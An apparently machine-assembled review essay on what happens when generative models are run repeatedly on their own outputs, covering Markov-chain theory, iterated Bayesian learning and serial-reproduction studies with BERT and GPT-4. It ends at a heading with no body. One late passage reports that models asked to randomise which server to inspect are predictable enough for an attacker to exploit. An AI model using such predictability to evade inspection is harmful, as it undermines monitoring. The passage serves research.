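# Drift and fixed points when generative models are applied repeatedly to their own outputs

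## What it means to run a model on its own output

Running a generative model on its own output means feeding each image, text or program it produces back to it as the next input, many times, without changing the model. The composer Alvin Lucier did this with a room in 1969. For "I Am Sitting in a Room" he recorded himself reading a short text aloud, played the tape back into the room while a second machine recorded the result, and repeated the process with each new tape. The CD version runs through 32 repetitions in about 40 minutes. By the end no word is intelligible, and only the rhythm of the speech and a few ringing tones remain.

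A room strengthens some frequencies and weakens others in the same way on every pass, so the differences multiply. If two frequencies start out equally loud and the room returns one at 90% of the strength of the other on each pass, the weaker one is down to about 3% of the stronger after 32 passes. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) uses the piece as an analogy for repeated image processing. In his notes on the recording in DRAM's *Alvin Lucier*, Nicolas Collins points out that only the tones shared by the voice and the room survive. The analogy is limited because a generative model can add things that the input never contained, whereas a room can only filter what it receives.

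Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture, then used the description as the next text (*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*). After 100 rounds, very different starting texts had led to about a dozen stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had a small language model rephrase "We begin with a prologue" and then repeatedly rephrase its own output (*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*). The model alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue".

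### States, operators and end points

Each of these loops has a state, which is whatever passes from one step to the next (a tape, a picture, a sentence), and an operator, which is everything that turns one state into the next. The operator includes the model, the instruction, the settings and any conversion between formats. Geng and colleagues write one step as

s(t+1) ~ T(· | s(t))

When a model runs on its own output, the next state is a random draw from a distribution T that depends only on the present state, so the process is a Markov chain. The operator that produces each new state can have several stages. If a model translates an English sentence into French and back, the probability of ending at a given English sentence is a sum over all possible intermediate French sentences. An end state therefore results from the whole operator, and attributing it to the model alone requires further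 evidence.

A fixed point is a state that the operator returns unchanged, and a cycle is a short sequence of states that the loop repeats. An attractor is a state or set of states that the loop reaches from many starting points and then stays in or near, and its basin is the set of those starting points. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) gives an example in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator that removes noise in stages. The experiment holds the noise-removing network at one noise level and repeatedly feeds its output back in. An image that the network memorised in training comes back unchanged, so it is a fixed point. When a grey square covers part of that image, the loop fills in the missing part and recovers the memorised image, so the damaged copy is in the basin. At a larger noise level, the same damaged copy moves away from the memorised image and does not return, so changing only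 the noise level moved the edge of the basin.

An operator is a contraction if each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some number c below 1. After n steps the distance is at most cⁿ times what it was, and every starting point leads to the same fixed point. Tacheny (2025) concedes in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* that nobody can check this condition for a language model with a prompt, because the operator has no closed formula and its states are pieces of text with no natural distance between them. Researchers borrow these terms when they observe that a run stays in a small region for as long as they watch it.

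### Greedy decoding, sampling and a two-word example

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score z. A setting called temperature, τ, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σᵥ exp(z(v)/τ)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. Halving it squares the odds between any two tokens, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable token, so the same state always gives the same next state, apart from small variations in the hardware. Since there are finitely many texts below any given length, a greedy loop with outputs of bounded length must eventually return to a text it has already produced, and from then on it repeats exactly. Because every such loop ends in a fixed point or a cycle, the informative results are how soon it gets there and which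 fixed point or cycle it reaches.

A simple example is a rewriter with only two words, "big" and "large". At each step it changes "big" to "large" with probability 0.9 and "large" to "big" with probability 0.1; otherwise it leaves the word alone. Under greedy decoding, "big" becomes "large" and "large" never changes. Under sampling, the word keeps changing occasionally. If x is the long-run share of time spent on "large", departures from "large" must balance arrivals, so 0.1x = 0.9(1 − x), which gives x = 0.9. This split of 90% "large" and 10% "big" is called the stationary distribution because another step leaves it unchanged.

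If the second probability, that of changing "large" to "big", rises from 0.1 to 0.6, greedy decoding switches between the two words at every step. Under sampling, the long-run share of time spent on "large", x, satisfies 0.6x = 0.9(1 − x), so x is 60%. The same probabilities therefore produce either strict alternation or a mild preference for "large", depending on the decoding setting. Neither the 50% share under greedy decoding nor the 60% share under sampling need match how often "large" occurs relative to "big" in the rewriter's training text, because the shares depend only on the probabilities of switching.

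### When a random loop forgets its start

After enough steps, a random loop's starting state may no longer affect the probabilities of where the loop is. For a finite set of states, this requires a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the loop eventually enters and never leaves, and within which it can get from any state to any other. The loop must also be aperiodic, meaning that the numbers of steps it can take to return to a state in that class are not all multiples of some whole number greater than one.

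In the two-word case, the influence of the starting word is multiplied at each step by one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this factor is zero, so the starting word has no influence after one step. With 0.9 and 0.6, it is −0.5, so the influence halves and changes sign at each step. For the greedy alternation, it is −1, so the influence never fades, and the loop is back on its starting word after any even number of steps.

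Suppose the rewriter also handles "small" and "little", and never exchanges them for "big" or "large". There are now two recurrent classes, and the starting point determines which pair the loop stays in permanently. If the rewriter does cross between pairs, but only once in a million steps on average, there is formally one class and one stationary distribution. But a run of 100 steps has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a crossing, so for practical purposes the loop still has two basins.

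This gap between theory and observation is very wide for language models. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which keeps appending tokens to its own text has a single recurrent class and a unique stationary distribution, provided that the state is the whole context (all the text the model can take in at once). In a toy model with two tokens and a context of three, the chain needed about 300 steps to reach that distribution at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. The paper's guarantee on speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another, which is at most one divided by the number of possible contexts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, this limit is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. A real model may converge far faster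 than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem gives no useful bound for a run of any feasible length. Common sampling methods also discard improbable tokens, which can split the single class into several.

Long runs also give reason for caution. In the last 50 steps of Geng and colleagues' 500-step rephrasing runs with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds or more of the chains were still producing sentences that had not appeared earlier in the chain. Hintze's image loops looked settled after about 100 rounds, but some of those that continued to 1,000 suddenly switched to a different stock motif several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*. When Vats and colleagues passed pictures back and forth between a horse-to-zebra converter and its reverse, with no randomness in the loop, the end state depended on the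 starting picture.

One general inequality does hold for all these loops. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution X is from a distribution Y:

D(X‖Y) = Σᵢ X(i) log( X(i) / Y(i) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions X and Y is zero when they agree, and it cannot grow when the same operator acts on both. The probability of arriving at a state j is a sum over all the states i that lead there, and this sum discards information about where the run came from. The log-sum inequality proves that the divergence cannot grow. If P(i,j) is the probability of going from i to j, the new divergence's term for j is at most the sum over i of X(i)P(i,j) log(X(i)/Y(i)), because P(i,j) cancels inside the logarithm. Summing this bound over all j gives the old divergence, since the probabilities P(i,j) for each i sum to one.

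If the rewriter has probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, X always starts on "big", and Y starts on either word with equal chance, one sampled step cuts the divergence from 0.69 to 0.17. Under greedy decoding the divergence stays at 0.69, because Y remains half and half while X flips from one certain word to the other. The inequality guarantees only that the divergence cannot grow, so an operator that changed nothing would also satisfy it. Convergence to one end state still requires the single recurrent class and the absence of periodicity. The inequality also concerns distributions over exact states, so two individual runs can drift apart in meaning without violating it.

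### Measuring drift

Long texts and images rarely repeat exactly, so researchers mostly measure how similar they are. An embedding model converts each text or image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar content produces vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

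Step-to-step drift is the distance between a state and the previous one, while cumulative drift is the distance between the current state and the starting state. The two can differ greatly in the same run. In Hintze and colleagues' loops, step-to-step drift levelled off after about 20 rounds at between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on temperature, while cumulative drift rose to about 0.85 or slightly more. Each picture resembled the previous one fairly well but had little to do with the original prompt.

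Low step-to-step drift is weak evidence that a loop has settled. A run that turns by one degree at every step has a step-to-step distance of 0.00015, which would look like zero on any plot, but after 90 steps in the same direction it is at right angles to its start. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) infers that a picture-and-description loop converges rapidly because consecutive outputs are very similar, and therefore uses a single pass in its main experiments. That inference would also need the cumulative curve. A loop can also settle without its step-to-step drift ever falling to zero, as when it alternates between two sentences. Vats and colleagues look for a plateau in both measures and treat it as evidence of a stationary regime. This seems a sensible standard, though a loop could still wander at a constant distance from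 its start.

Tacheny notes that embedding models crowd their outputs into a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences can have high raw similarity scores. Tacheny therefore rescales the scores against human judgments of similarity, which makes a threshold easier to interpret and preserves the order of the scores.

### Conversations, and the contrast with retraining

The formula for one step holds only if the state contains everything that the next step depends on. For a rephrasing loop, the last sentence is enough. In a conversation, each reply depends on all the earlier turns, so the process is Markovian only if the state is the whole transcript. Enlarging the state is a standard fix. When Geng and colleagues alternated between prompts, for example, the state had to include which prompt came next.

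A transcript grows with every turn, so it cannot return to an earlier value, and a conversation has no fixed point in the strict sense until the text overflows the context and the oldest part drops out. The term "attractor" is therefore used more loosely for conversations. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, let copies of the same model debate each other and compared embeddings of the final turns. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's end points was greater than the typical spread of its own. They call these clusters "attractor-like basins", although the clusters are regions where conversations end up rather than sets of starting points.

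Another shortcut is to reduce each turn to a label. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded only whether a model refused a request. On one set of requests, averaged over three open models, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67. By the same arithmetic as in the two-word example, a turn's influence is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, leaving about 6% after five turns. Some of this persistence may come from the requests, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar ones next to each other.

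Running a model repeatedly on its own output differs from model collapse, the loss of variety that sets in when developers train each generation of a model on the output of the last. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten such generations. Rare forms can disappear permanently under this kind of training. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calculates that a word of frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, in which case a simple word-counting model fitted to that batch alone can never produce it. When the weights stay fixed, the model itself does not lose these forms. The variety of its output can even increase, as it does when a sampled loop starts from one sentence and produces many different ones.

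### What the end states might show

Researchers disagree about what an end state is evidence of. Hintze attributes the stock scenes largely to the training data. If so, they reflect the model's learned prior, meaning what it tends to produce before specific evidence changes its output. A theorem about iterated learning, in which each learner infers something from the previous learner's output, lends support to this view because, under its assumptions, the chain converges to the learners' prior. Tacheny emphasises the procedure instead. With the same model, a prompt to rephrase led to a stable region and a prompt to negate did not, and Tacheny concludes that the operator, not the model, controls the outcome. Ko and Geiping review another explanation, for conversations, based on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable character. On this account,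 when no human takes part, the character drifts towards whatever post-training reinforced most.

The experiments so far settle less than their conclusions suggest. Tacheny varied the prompt with the model fixed and found that the prompt matters, while Ko and Geiping varied the model within a fixed debate format and found that the model matters. Both results are expected if T depends on all of its components. The views differ on narrower questions: whether an end state survives a change of instruction, decoding or file format when the model is fixed; whether models with different training data reach the same end state under the same instruction; whether a text predictor and the assistant made from it reach different end states; and whether the most common end states are also the outputs the model produces most readily when asked once.

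## The case that end states show what a model has learned

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced serial reproduction, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person studies a story or drawing and reproduces it from memory, then each person after that does the same with the previous person's version. People forget details and fill the gaps with what they expect, so the last version is often very different from the first. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reviews later work on such chains, which predicts that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the content drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of eight people got better at unfamiliar video games by leaving messages for one another, but each person could also learn from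 the game itself.

The argument also applies to a generative model run repeatedly on its own output. A description of a picture leaves out most of the picture, so an image generator working from the description has to supply the rest. Each further round loses more of the original and supplies more in its place. Because the starting picture enters only once and the model's own tendencies enter at every step, only those tendencies should be left after enough steps. If so, the dozen or so stock scenes in Hintze and colleagues' image loops are roughly a sample of what the models had learned to treat as likely in pictures.

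### A proof for learners who sample

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a prior P(h), which is the probability of every hypothesis h before seeing any data, and a likelihood P(d|h), which is the probability of data d if h is true. After seeing d, the learner computes the posterior

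P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

where P(d) is the sum of P(d|h)P(h) over all hypotheses. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and generates new data from it. The next learner, who has the same prior and likelihood, starts from those data.

To see where this leads, suppose that the present learner holds each hypothesis j with exactly its prior probability P(j). The probability that the next learner holds hypothesis i is then

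Σⱼ Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j) P(j)

Summing P(d|j)P(j) over j gives P(d), and by Bayes' rule P(i|d)P(d) equals P(d|i)P(i). Summing P(d|i) over all possible data gives one, which leaves P(i). The next learner therefore also holds i with probability P(i), so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain. If every hypothesis has some chance of producing every possible set of data, the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other in one step. This meets the conditions for the chain to converge to the prior wherever it starts.

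Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the procedure as a Gibbs sampler, a standard statistical method for sampling from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. Here the two variables are the hypothesis and the data, and the learners alternately draw each one given the other.

A small example shows the theorem at work. There are two hypotheses, h1 with prior probability 0.8 and h2 with 0.2. Each learner sees one datum, either a or b. Datum a has probability 0.75 under h1 and 0.25 under h2. The overall probability of a is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and that of b is 0.35. The posterior probabilities of h1 are

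P(h1|a) = 0.60 / 0.65 ≈ 0.923

P(h1|b) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.571

A learner who holds h1 produces a three times in four, and a learner who holds h2 produces it one time in four. The probability that the next learner holds h1 is therefore

from h1: 0.75 × 0.923 + 0.25 × 0.571 ≈ 0.835

from h2: 0.25 × 0.923 + 0.75 × 0.571 ≈ 0.659

As in the two-word example, the long-run share x of time in h1 satisfies 0.165x = 0.659(1 − x), so x = 0.8, which is the prior probability of h1. A chain that starts in h2 has a 66% chance of being in h1 after one step, 78% after two and just under 80% after three.

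An observer of an image or text loop sees the data and not the hypotheses, but the data also reflect the prior. In the example, *a* turns up 65% of the time, which is its overall probability under the prior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this match between frequency and prior probability holds generally, including for learners who average over all hypotheses without choosing one. The argument can therefore apply to a language model that contains nothing like an explicit hypothesis.

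The chain also never comes to rest. It spends a fifth of its time in h2 however long it runs. Convergence to the prior means that a large set of chains ends up distributed like the prior, while each chain keeps moving. A loop that freezes on one sentence has not converged in this sense, unless the prior puts nearly all its weight on that sentence. The theorem does not cover loops with greedy decoding, and learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis can end up with a distribution that depends on the noise in the data as well as on the prior.

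### Speed and destination

The amount of data each learner passes on affects only how fast the chain converges. In the example, with one datum per step, 18% of the starting hypothesis's influence survives each step, and it takes three steps for that influence to fall below 1%. With three data per step, 45% survives and it takes six steps. With ten, 84% survives and it takes 28. In all three cases the chain still ends up spending 80% of its time in h1. In the extreme case, the data identify the hypothesis with certainty, so every learner adopts its predecessor's hypothesis and the chain never leaves its starting point.

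Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, had earlier shown the same thing in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Four were compositional, meaning that the parts of an utterance stood for the parts of its meaning, and the other 256 matched utterances to meanings arbitrarily. Whether learners saw one, three or ten examples, each language appeared in proportion to its prior probability, although with ten examples the chain could stay in one language for hundreds of steps. When they cut the total prior probability of the compositional languages from 0.5 to 0.01, those languages no longer emerged. Other researchers had attributed the emergence of compositional language to the limited number of examples passed between generations. Griffiths and Kalish concluded that repeated transmission only drives the process and that researchers should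 study the learners' assumptions.

The strong form of the prior view implies that loops with sloppy and careful copying should reach the same end distribution, and that the sloppy loop should get there sooner. This is hard to test on real models, because an instruction to copy more carefully probably changes both the model's prior and how much information each step preserves.

Griffiths and Kalish also use "prior" broadly, to mean everything that makes a learner more or less ready to adopt a hypothesis, including memory limits and the tendencies of the learning method. For a chat model, this would include the training text, the later training that made it an assistant, and the instruction in the prompt. An end state could match the prior in this sense and still be poor evidence of what was in the training data.

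### Whether language models fill gaps from a prior

The theorem needs learners that lean on their prior when evidence is short. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a simple version of this in the weights of four families of open language models. A single direction in a model's final layer encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The model's probability for the next token w then splits, approximately, into two factors:

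p(w | context) ∝ f(w)^λ × L(w)

Here f(w) is the token's general frequency, L(w) is the support it gets from the context, and λ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency, from not at all at 0 to in full at 1.

In Llama 3.2 3B, λ rose as the researchers made the opening of a prompt vaguer, from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". Across 200 encyclopedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text accumulated, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. When they spliced two unrelated articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Reliance on the prior therefore depends on how informative the context is rather than on its length, as the argument about loops requires.

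But token frequency is a crude prior, and larger models generally rely on it less. In Llama 3.1 70B, λ went below zero on coherent text, so the model was penalising common tokens. We should therefore not expect a loop through a large model to drift towards the most common words. A model filling a gap in a story or a picture would draw on much richer expectations, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

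The theorem also assumes that learners update correctly, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested models on sequences of biased coin flips in the prompt. It concludes that they do something like Bayesian updating in simple cases, and that poor priors may explain errors in harder ones. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) tested harder cases, including medical prediction. They had models predict outcomes for random inputs, then fitted a linear formula to the predictions to recover the weights each model was implicitly using. They did this with and without training examples in the prompt, and checked whether using Bayes' rule to update the weights found without examples would give the weights found with them. On real datasets, it did so inconsistently.

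### Chains with BERT

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, applied Bartlett's method to BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanked-out tokens. At each step, they blanked out one randomly chosen token in a sentence and drew a replacement from BERT's probabilities given the rest. The random choice matters because BERT's predictions for different positions need not be consistent with one another, so different fixed orders can lead to different end distributions.

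The researchers discarded the first 1,000 rounds of each chain and then kept one sentence in every 500 rounds, until they had 5,000. They ranked words by frequency in these sentences and in the kind of text BERT had learned from, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. However, the chains produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions, and some scientific-looking words that do not exist, such as "neopomphorus".

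This is good evidence that an end distribution can reflect training data, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each step of the loop was the task BERT was trained to do, which is not true when a chat model paraphrases a paragraph. Some chains also got stuck, repeating one sentence for 5,000 rounds, because once a phrase like "Papua New Guinea" had formed, replacing any single word of it was very unlikely. The researchers therefore gave each chain a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of starting again from blanks. Without these restarts, the time a chain spent on a sentence would have reflected how hard it was to leave by changing one word at a time, rather than the sentence's overall probability under BERT.

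### Chains with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) conducted the first large test on a chat model in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. For each of several tasks, they ran 100 chains of 12 iterations with GPT-4, using temperature 1 so that its answers would be samples from its output distribution.

In the lifespan task, a program tells GPT-4 the present age of a randomly chosen man and asks what age he will reach. Suppose the answer is 80. The program then draws a new age at random between 1 and 80, say 31, and asks the same question about a 31-year-old. The draw is uniform, on the assumption that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. Only the new age carries over to the next step, and it gives little information about how long the man will live, so GPT-4 must rely mostly on what it has already learned. These chains settled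 after about two steps. Chains about the box-office takings of films, which vary far more than lifespans, needed about 11 of the 12 steps.

In the task on causes, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a certain gene switched on without a protein present, and how many of 16 with it. It then predicted how many of 100 new fragments would have the gene switched on in each condition. From these two answers, the program estimated the strengths of the background causes and of the protein, and used them to simulate the next set of counts. Twenty-five chains started from each of four pairs of strengths. According to a statistical test, the chains had converged by step 7 when the protein switched the gene on, and by step 8 when it switched the gene off.

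Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the recovered prior helped predict new causal judgments. They collected these judgments from GPT-4, with samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and compared them with the predictions of Bayesian models that differed only in their prior.

| Protein's effect | Measure | Uniform prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches gene on | Correlation with GPT-4's judgments | 0.85 | 0.86 |
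| Switches gene on | Root-mean-square error | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Switches gene off | Correlation with GPT-4's judgments | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Switches gene off | Root-mean-square error | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior did better than a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally probable, on three of the four measures. A third prior, from the psychological literature, did worse than both on all four. This is the right kind of test because it checks whether the end states of a loop predict behaviour outside the loop. But the uniform prior did nearly as well as the recovered one, so the result only weakly supports the claim that the chains found the prior GPT-4 was using.

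The recovered priors also resembled those that earlier researchers had obtained from people, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye, from published figures. One exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate. GPT-4's distribution was closer to the truth, which suggests that its end states reflected historical knowledge that most people lack.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, repeated two of the tasks on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. For lifespans, every model's chains reached similar distributions from all starting points, as the theorem predicts. For coin flips, the results varied by model. In the original study, GPT-4's chains had ended with coins that landed nearly always heads or nearly always tails. In the new study, two Claude models' chains centred on fair coins, while GPT-4o's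 ended almost entirely on heads. Cui and Yu argue that some of these extreme results are a "false prior" created by the iteration itself.

Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on questions to which GPT-4 would not give a clear answer. Asked directly when superhuman AI would arrive, GPT-4 apologised and offered vague ranges of dates. The chains gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These figures deserve less trust than the lifespans. For superhuman AI, the program drew a date for human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer, then prompted GPT-4 to predict when superhuman AI would follow, and nobody knows whether GPT-4 relates the two dates in that way.

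*PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how people read facial expressions, raises this as a general problem. The experimenter chooses the rule that generates the data, and if the learner assumes a different rule, the chain can settle somewhere other than the prior. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the learners still believe that a has probability 0.75 under h1 and 0.25 under h2, but the program generates it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The chain then spends 84% of its time in h1 instead of 80%, a modest error that more iterations would not reduce.

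### Priors recovered by other methods

If end states show what a model has learned, other ways of measuring its prior should give the same answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, developed a method that doesn't require feeding a model its own outputs. They give the model many questions that contain no evidence for any answer and record the probability it assigns to each option. They treat the log ratios of these probabilities as noisy measurements of one underlying prior. Because the questions contain no evidence, the estimate is close to a plain average of these measurements.

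One test used ciphers that shift every letter by the same number of places. The researchers showed three small models random strings, for which all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and asked for the shift. Each model clearly favoured certain shifts, which differed between models. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on one small shift, perhaps because the classical Caesar cipher moves letters by three. Another test used questions about social groups that could not be answered from the text. The method could distinguish a model that mostly chose "unknown" but otherwise leaned towards the stereotype from one that guessed freely, both with and against the stereotype, even when the two had similar scores on a standard bias measure.

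These priors are easier to interpret than a chain's end states because no step feeds into another, but the method requires access to the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers. Cheng and colleagues did not run chains on the same questions, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Zhu and Griffiths. One could have Gemma repeatedly decode and re-encode noisy text to see whether it ends up at the shift with the highest prior probability.

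Different methods tend to give different answers when researchers compare them directly. Capstick and colleagues prompted models for an explicit prior, given as a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in a predictive formula. They found that the prior implicit in the same models' predictions was less informative. A model's predictions can thus fail to make full use of knowledge that the model provides when prompted.

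*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) compares four ways of finding which colours GPT-4 associates with six things, such as chocolate and lemons. Two methods used no loop and asked GPT-4 either for a colour code or whether a random colour matched. The other two were chains. In the choice chain, GPT-4 repeatedly picked the better match from the current colour and a new candidate. In the fill-in chain, it supplied one missing number of the colour code at a time.

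The researchers measured how far each method's results were from human answers, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For chocolate, the direct request scored 0.99, the choice chain 0.85 and the fill-in chain 0.95. For lavender, the scores were 1.00, 0.81 and 0.97. The scores are all high partly because the researchers spread 500 samples from each chain over 1,800 colour bins, but unequal distances from the same human data still suggest that the methods recovered different distributions. The disagreement between the two chains is the hardest to reconcile with the prior view, because both chains would converge to the same distribution if GPT-4 had one consistent distribution over the colours of chocolate and sampled from it faithfully.

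The choice chain assumes that a model picks option x over option y with probability p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)). *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) uses a formula of the same form but no loop. It has agents choose between pairs of claims, such as claims about which exposures raise the risk of a cancer, and estimates the relative strength of their beliefs from all the choices together. Running both procedures on the same pairs would show whether the loop makes a difference.

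*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) explains why the methods can disagree. Its procedure starts with a set of related items, such as a cat's breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. It repeatedly picks one item and has the model fill it in again, given all the others in shuffled order. The model's answers may not fit any single joint distribution. For example, its probabilities for coat given breed may be inconsistent with its probabilities for breed given coat. The procedure still converges, but to a compromise among these answers. The compromise is guaranteed to match what the model would write in one pass, with the items in random order, only if their order doesn't affect the model's probabilities, and it generally does.

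A model's judgments can become more accurate when it revises them repeatedly. Choi and colleagues had models judge 64 proposed answers to questions as true or false, either in one pass or by repeatedly revising each judgment in light of the others. On answers to school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 89% and that of OLMo 3 32B from 80% to 87%. On a set of common misconceptions, Llama's accuracy rose from 72% to 74% and OLMo's from 71% to 78%. With only four answers at a time, the gains on the mathematics problems shrank to one or two percentage points, while on the misconceptions Llama gained about four points and OLMo lost about two. The models had no outside help, so the improvement came from knowledge already in their weights that they had not used in a single pass. An end state can therefore reflect what a model has learned even when it differs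 from the model's single-pass answer.

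## The case that the procedure creates the end states

The theorem for learners who sample assumes that each learner draws from its posterior, knows how its data were generated and has the same prior as the previous learner. A loop through a language model can violate all three assumptions and still settle into a few states. On the opposing view, an end state is therefore a product of the whole operator. It may come from the decoding rule, the instruction or a conversion between formats, and need not match anything the model has learned. Loops also settle easily, and can do so even when the model's answers contradict one another, as in the procedure of Choi and colleagues.

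### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, h1 had a prior probability of 0.8 and a posterior probability of 0.923 after datum a and 0.571 after datum b. A learner who always picks the more probable hypothesis therefore picks h1 in both cases. The chain reaches h1 after one step and never leaves, so anyone estimating the prior from the end state would give h1 a prior probability of 1.

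If h1 has a prior of 0.7, its posterior after b drops to 0.44, and the learner picks h1 after a and h2 after b. Each hypothesis produces its less likely datum one time in four, and the chain switches whenever that happens, so it spends half its time in each. Every prior between 0.5 and 0.75 gives this even split, and every prior above 0.75 gives h1 all the time. The split also depends on how much data each learner passes on. With the original prior of 0.8, learners who pass on two data spend 87.5% of the time in h1, and learners who pass on three spend 97%. Sampling learners would spend 80% of the time in h1 however many data they passed on.

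Griffiths and Kalish worked out this case for two languages. The preferred language, which has the higher prior probability, takes over completely if the error rate in the data exceeds one minus that probability. Below that rate, its share does not depend on the prior. If the two languages agree about half of all objects and 5% of the data are wrong, the chain spends about 95% of its time in the preferred language for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95. This happens because data on which the languages agree are uninformative, and a maximising learner then always chooses the preferred language. For larger sets of hypotheses, Griffiths and Kalish had only an approximate result. They showed that the chain is a case of stochastic EM, which alternates between filling in missing data at random and choosing the best explanation of the completed data. Earlier work on stochastic EM suggests that the end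 distribution centres roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior probability.

Repeated transmission can greatly exaggerate a weak bias. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths gave maximising learners a weak preference for regular languages, which express all four of their meanings in the same way. Each fully regular language had 1.7 times the prior probability of each fully irregular one. After repeated transmission with ten examples per learner, it was about 4,300 times as probable. Together, the fully regular languages had 2% of the prior probability but made up 58% of the end distribution with ten examples per learner, 70% with six and 84% with three.

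Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, summarises this work as showing that maximising preserves the prior's ranking of hypotheses but magnifies the differences in their probability, and that different priors can lead to the same end distribution. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes from this that the strength of a learning bias may be unrelated to the strength of the pattern it produces. Similarly, if a loop always ends in the same stock scene, that scene may have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

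Greedy decoding is the nearest equivalent of maximising in a language model, and low temperatures fall between it and sampling at temperature 1. Suppose the hypothesis is a single token and the temperature is 0.5, which squares the odds. The odds of h1 after a rise from 12:1 to 144:1, and the odds after b rise from 4:3 to 16:9. The chain then spends 88% of its time in h1.

A temperature of 1 does not guarantee faithful sampling either. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) prompted three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. An attacker who targets the least inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against truly random choices, but would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time against the models' choices over 1,024 separate calls. In similar tests, the models described the target distribution well in their written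 reasoning, but their answers did not follow it, and no setting of temperature or the cut-offs for improbable tokens fixed this. When Qwen3-8B had to name a random digit without reasoning first, it put about two thirds of its probability on one digit. Before post-training, the same model gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%.

Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce random digits one after another in a small loop. When the prompt contained all the earlier digits, the new digits were close to uniform. When it contained only the last digit, they were strongly biased, and their correlation with earlier digits changed sign with each step back. The model and the task were the same in both runs, so the difference came from how many earlier digits the loop carried forward.

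### A false prior from coin flips

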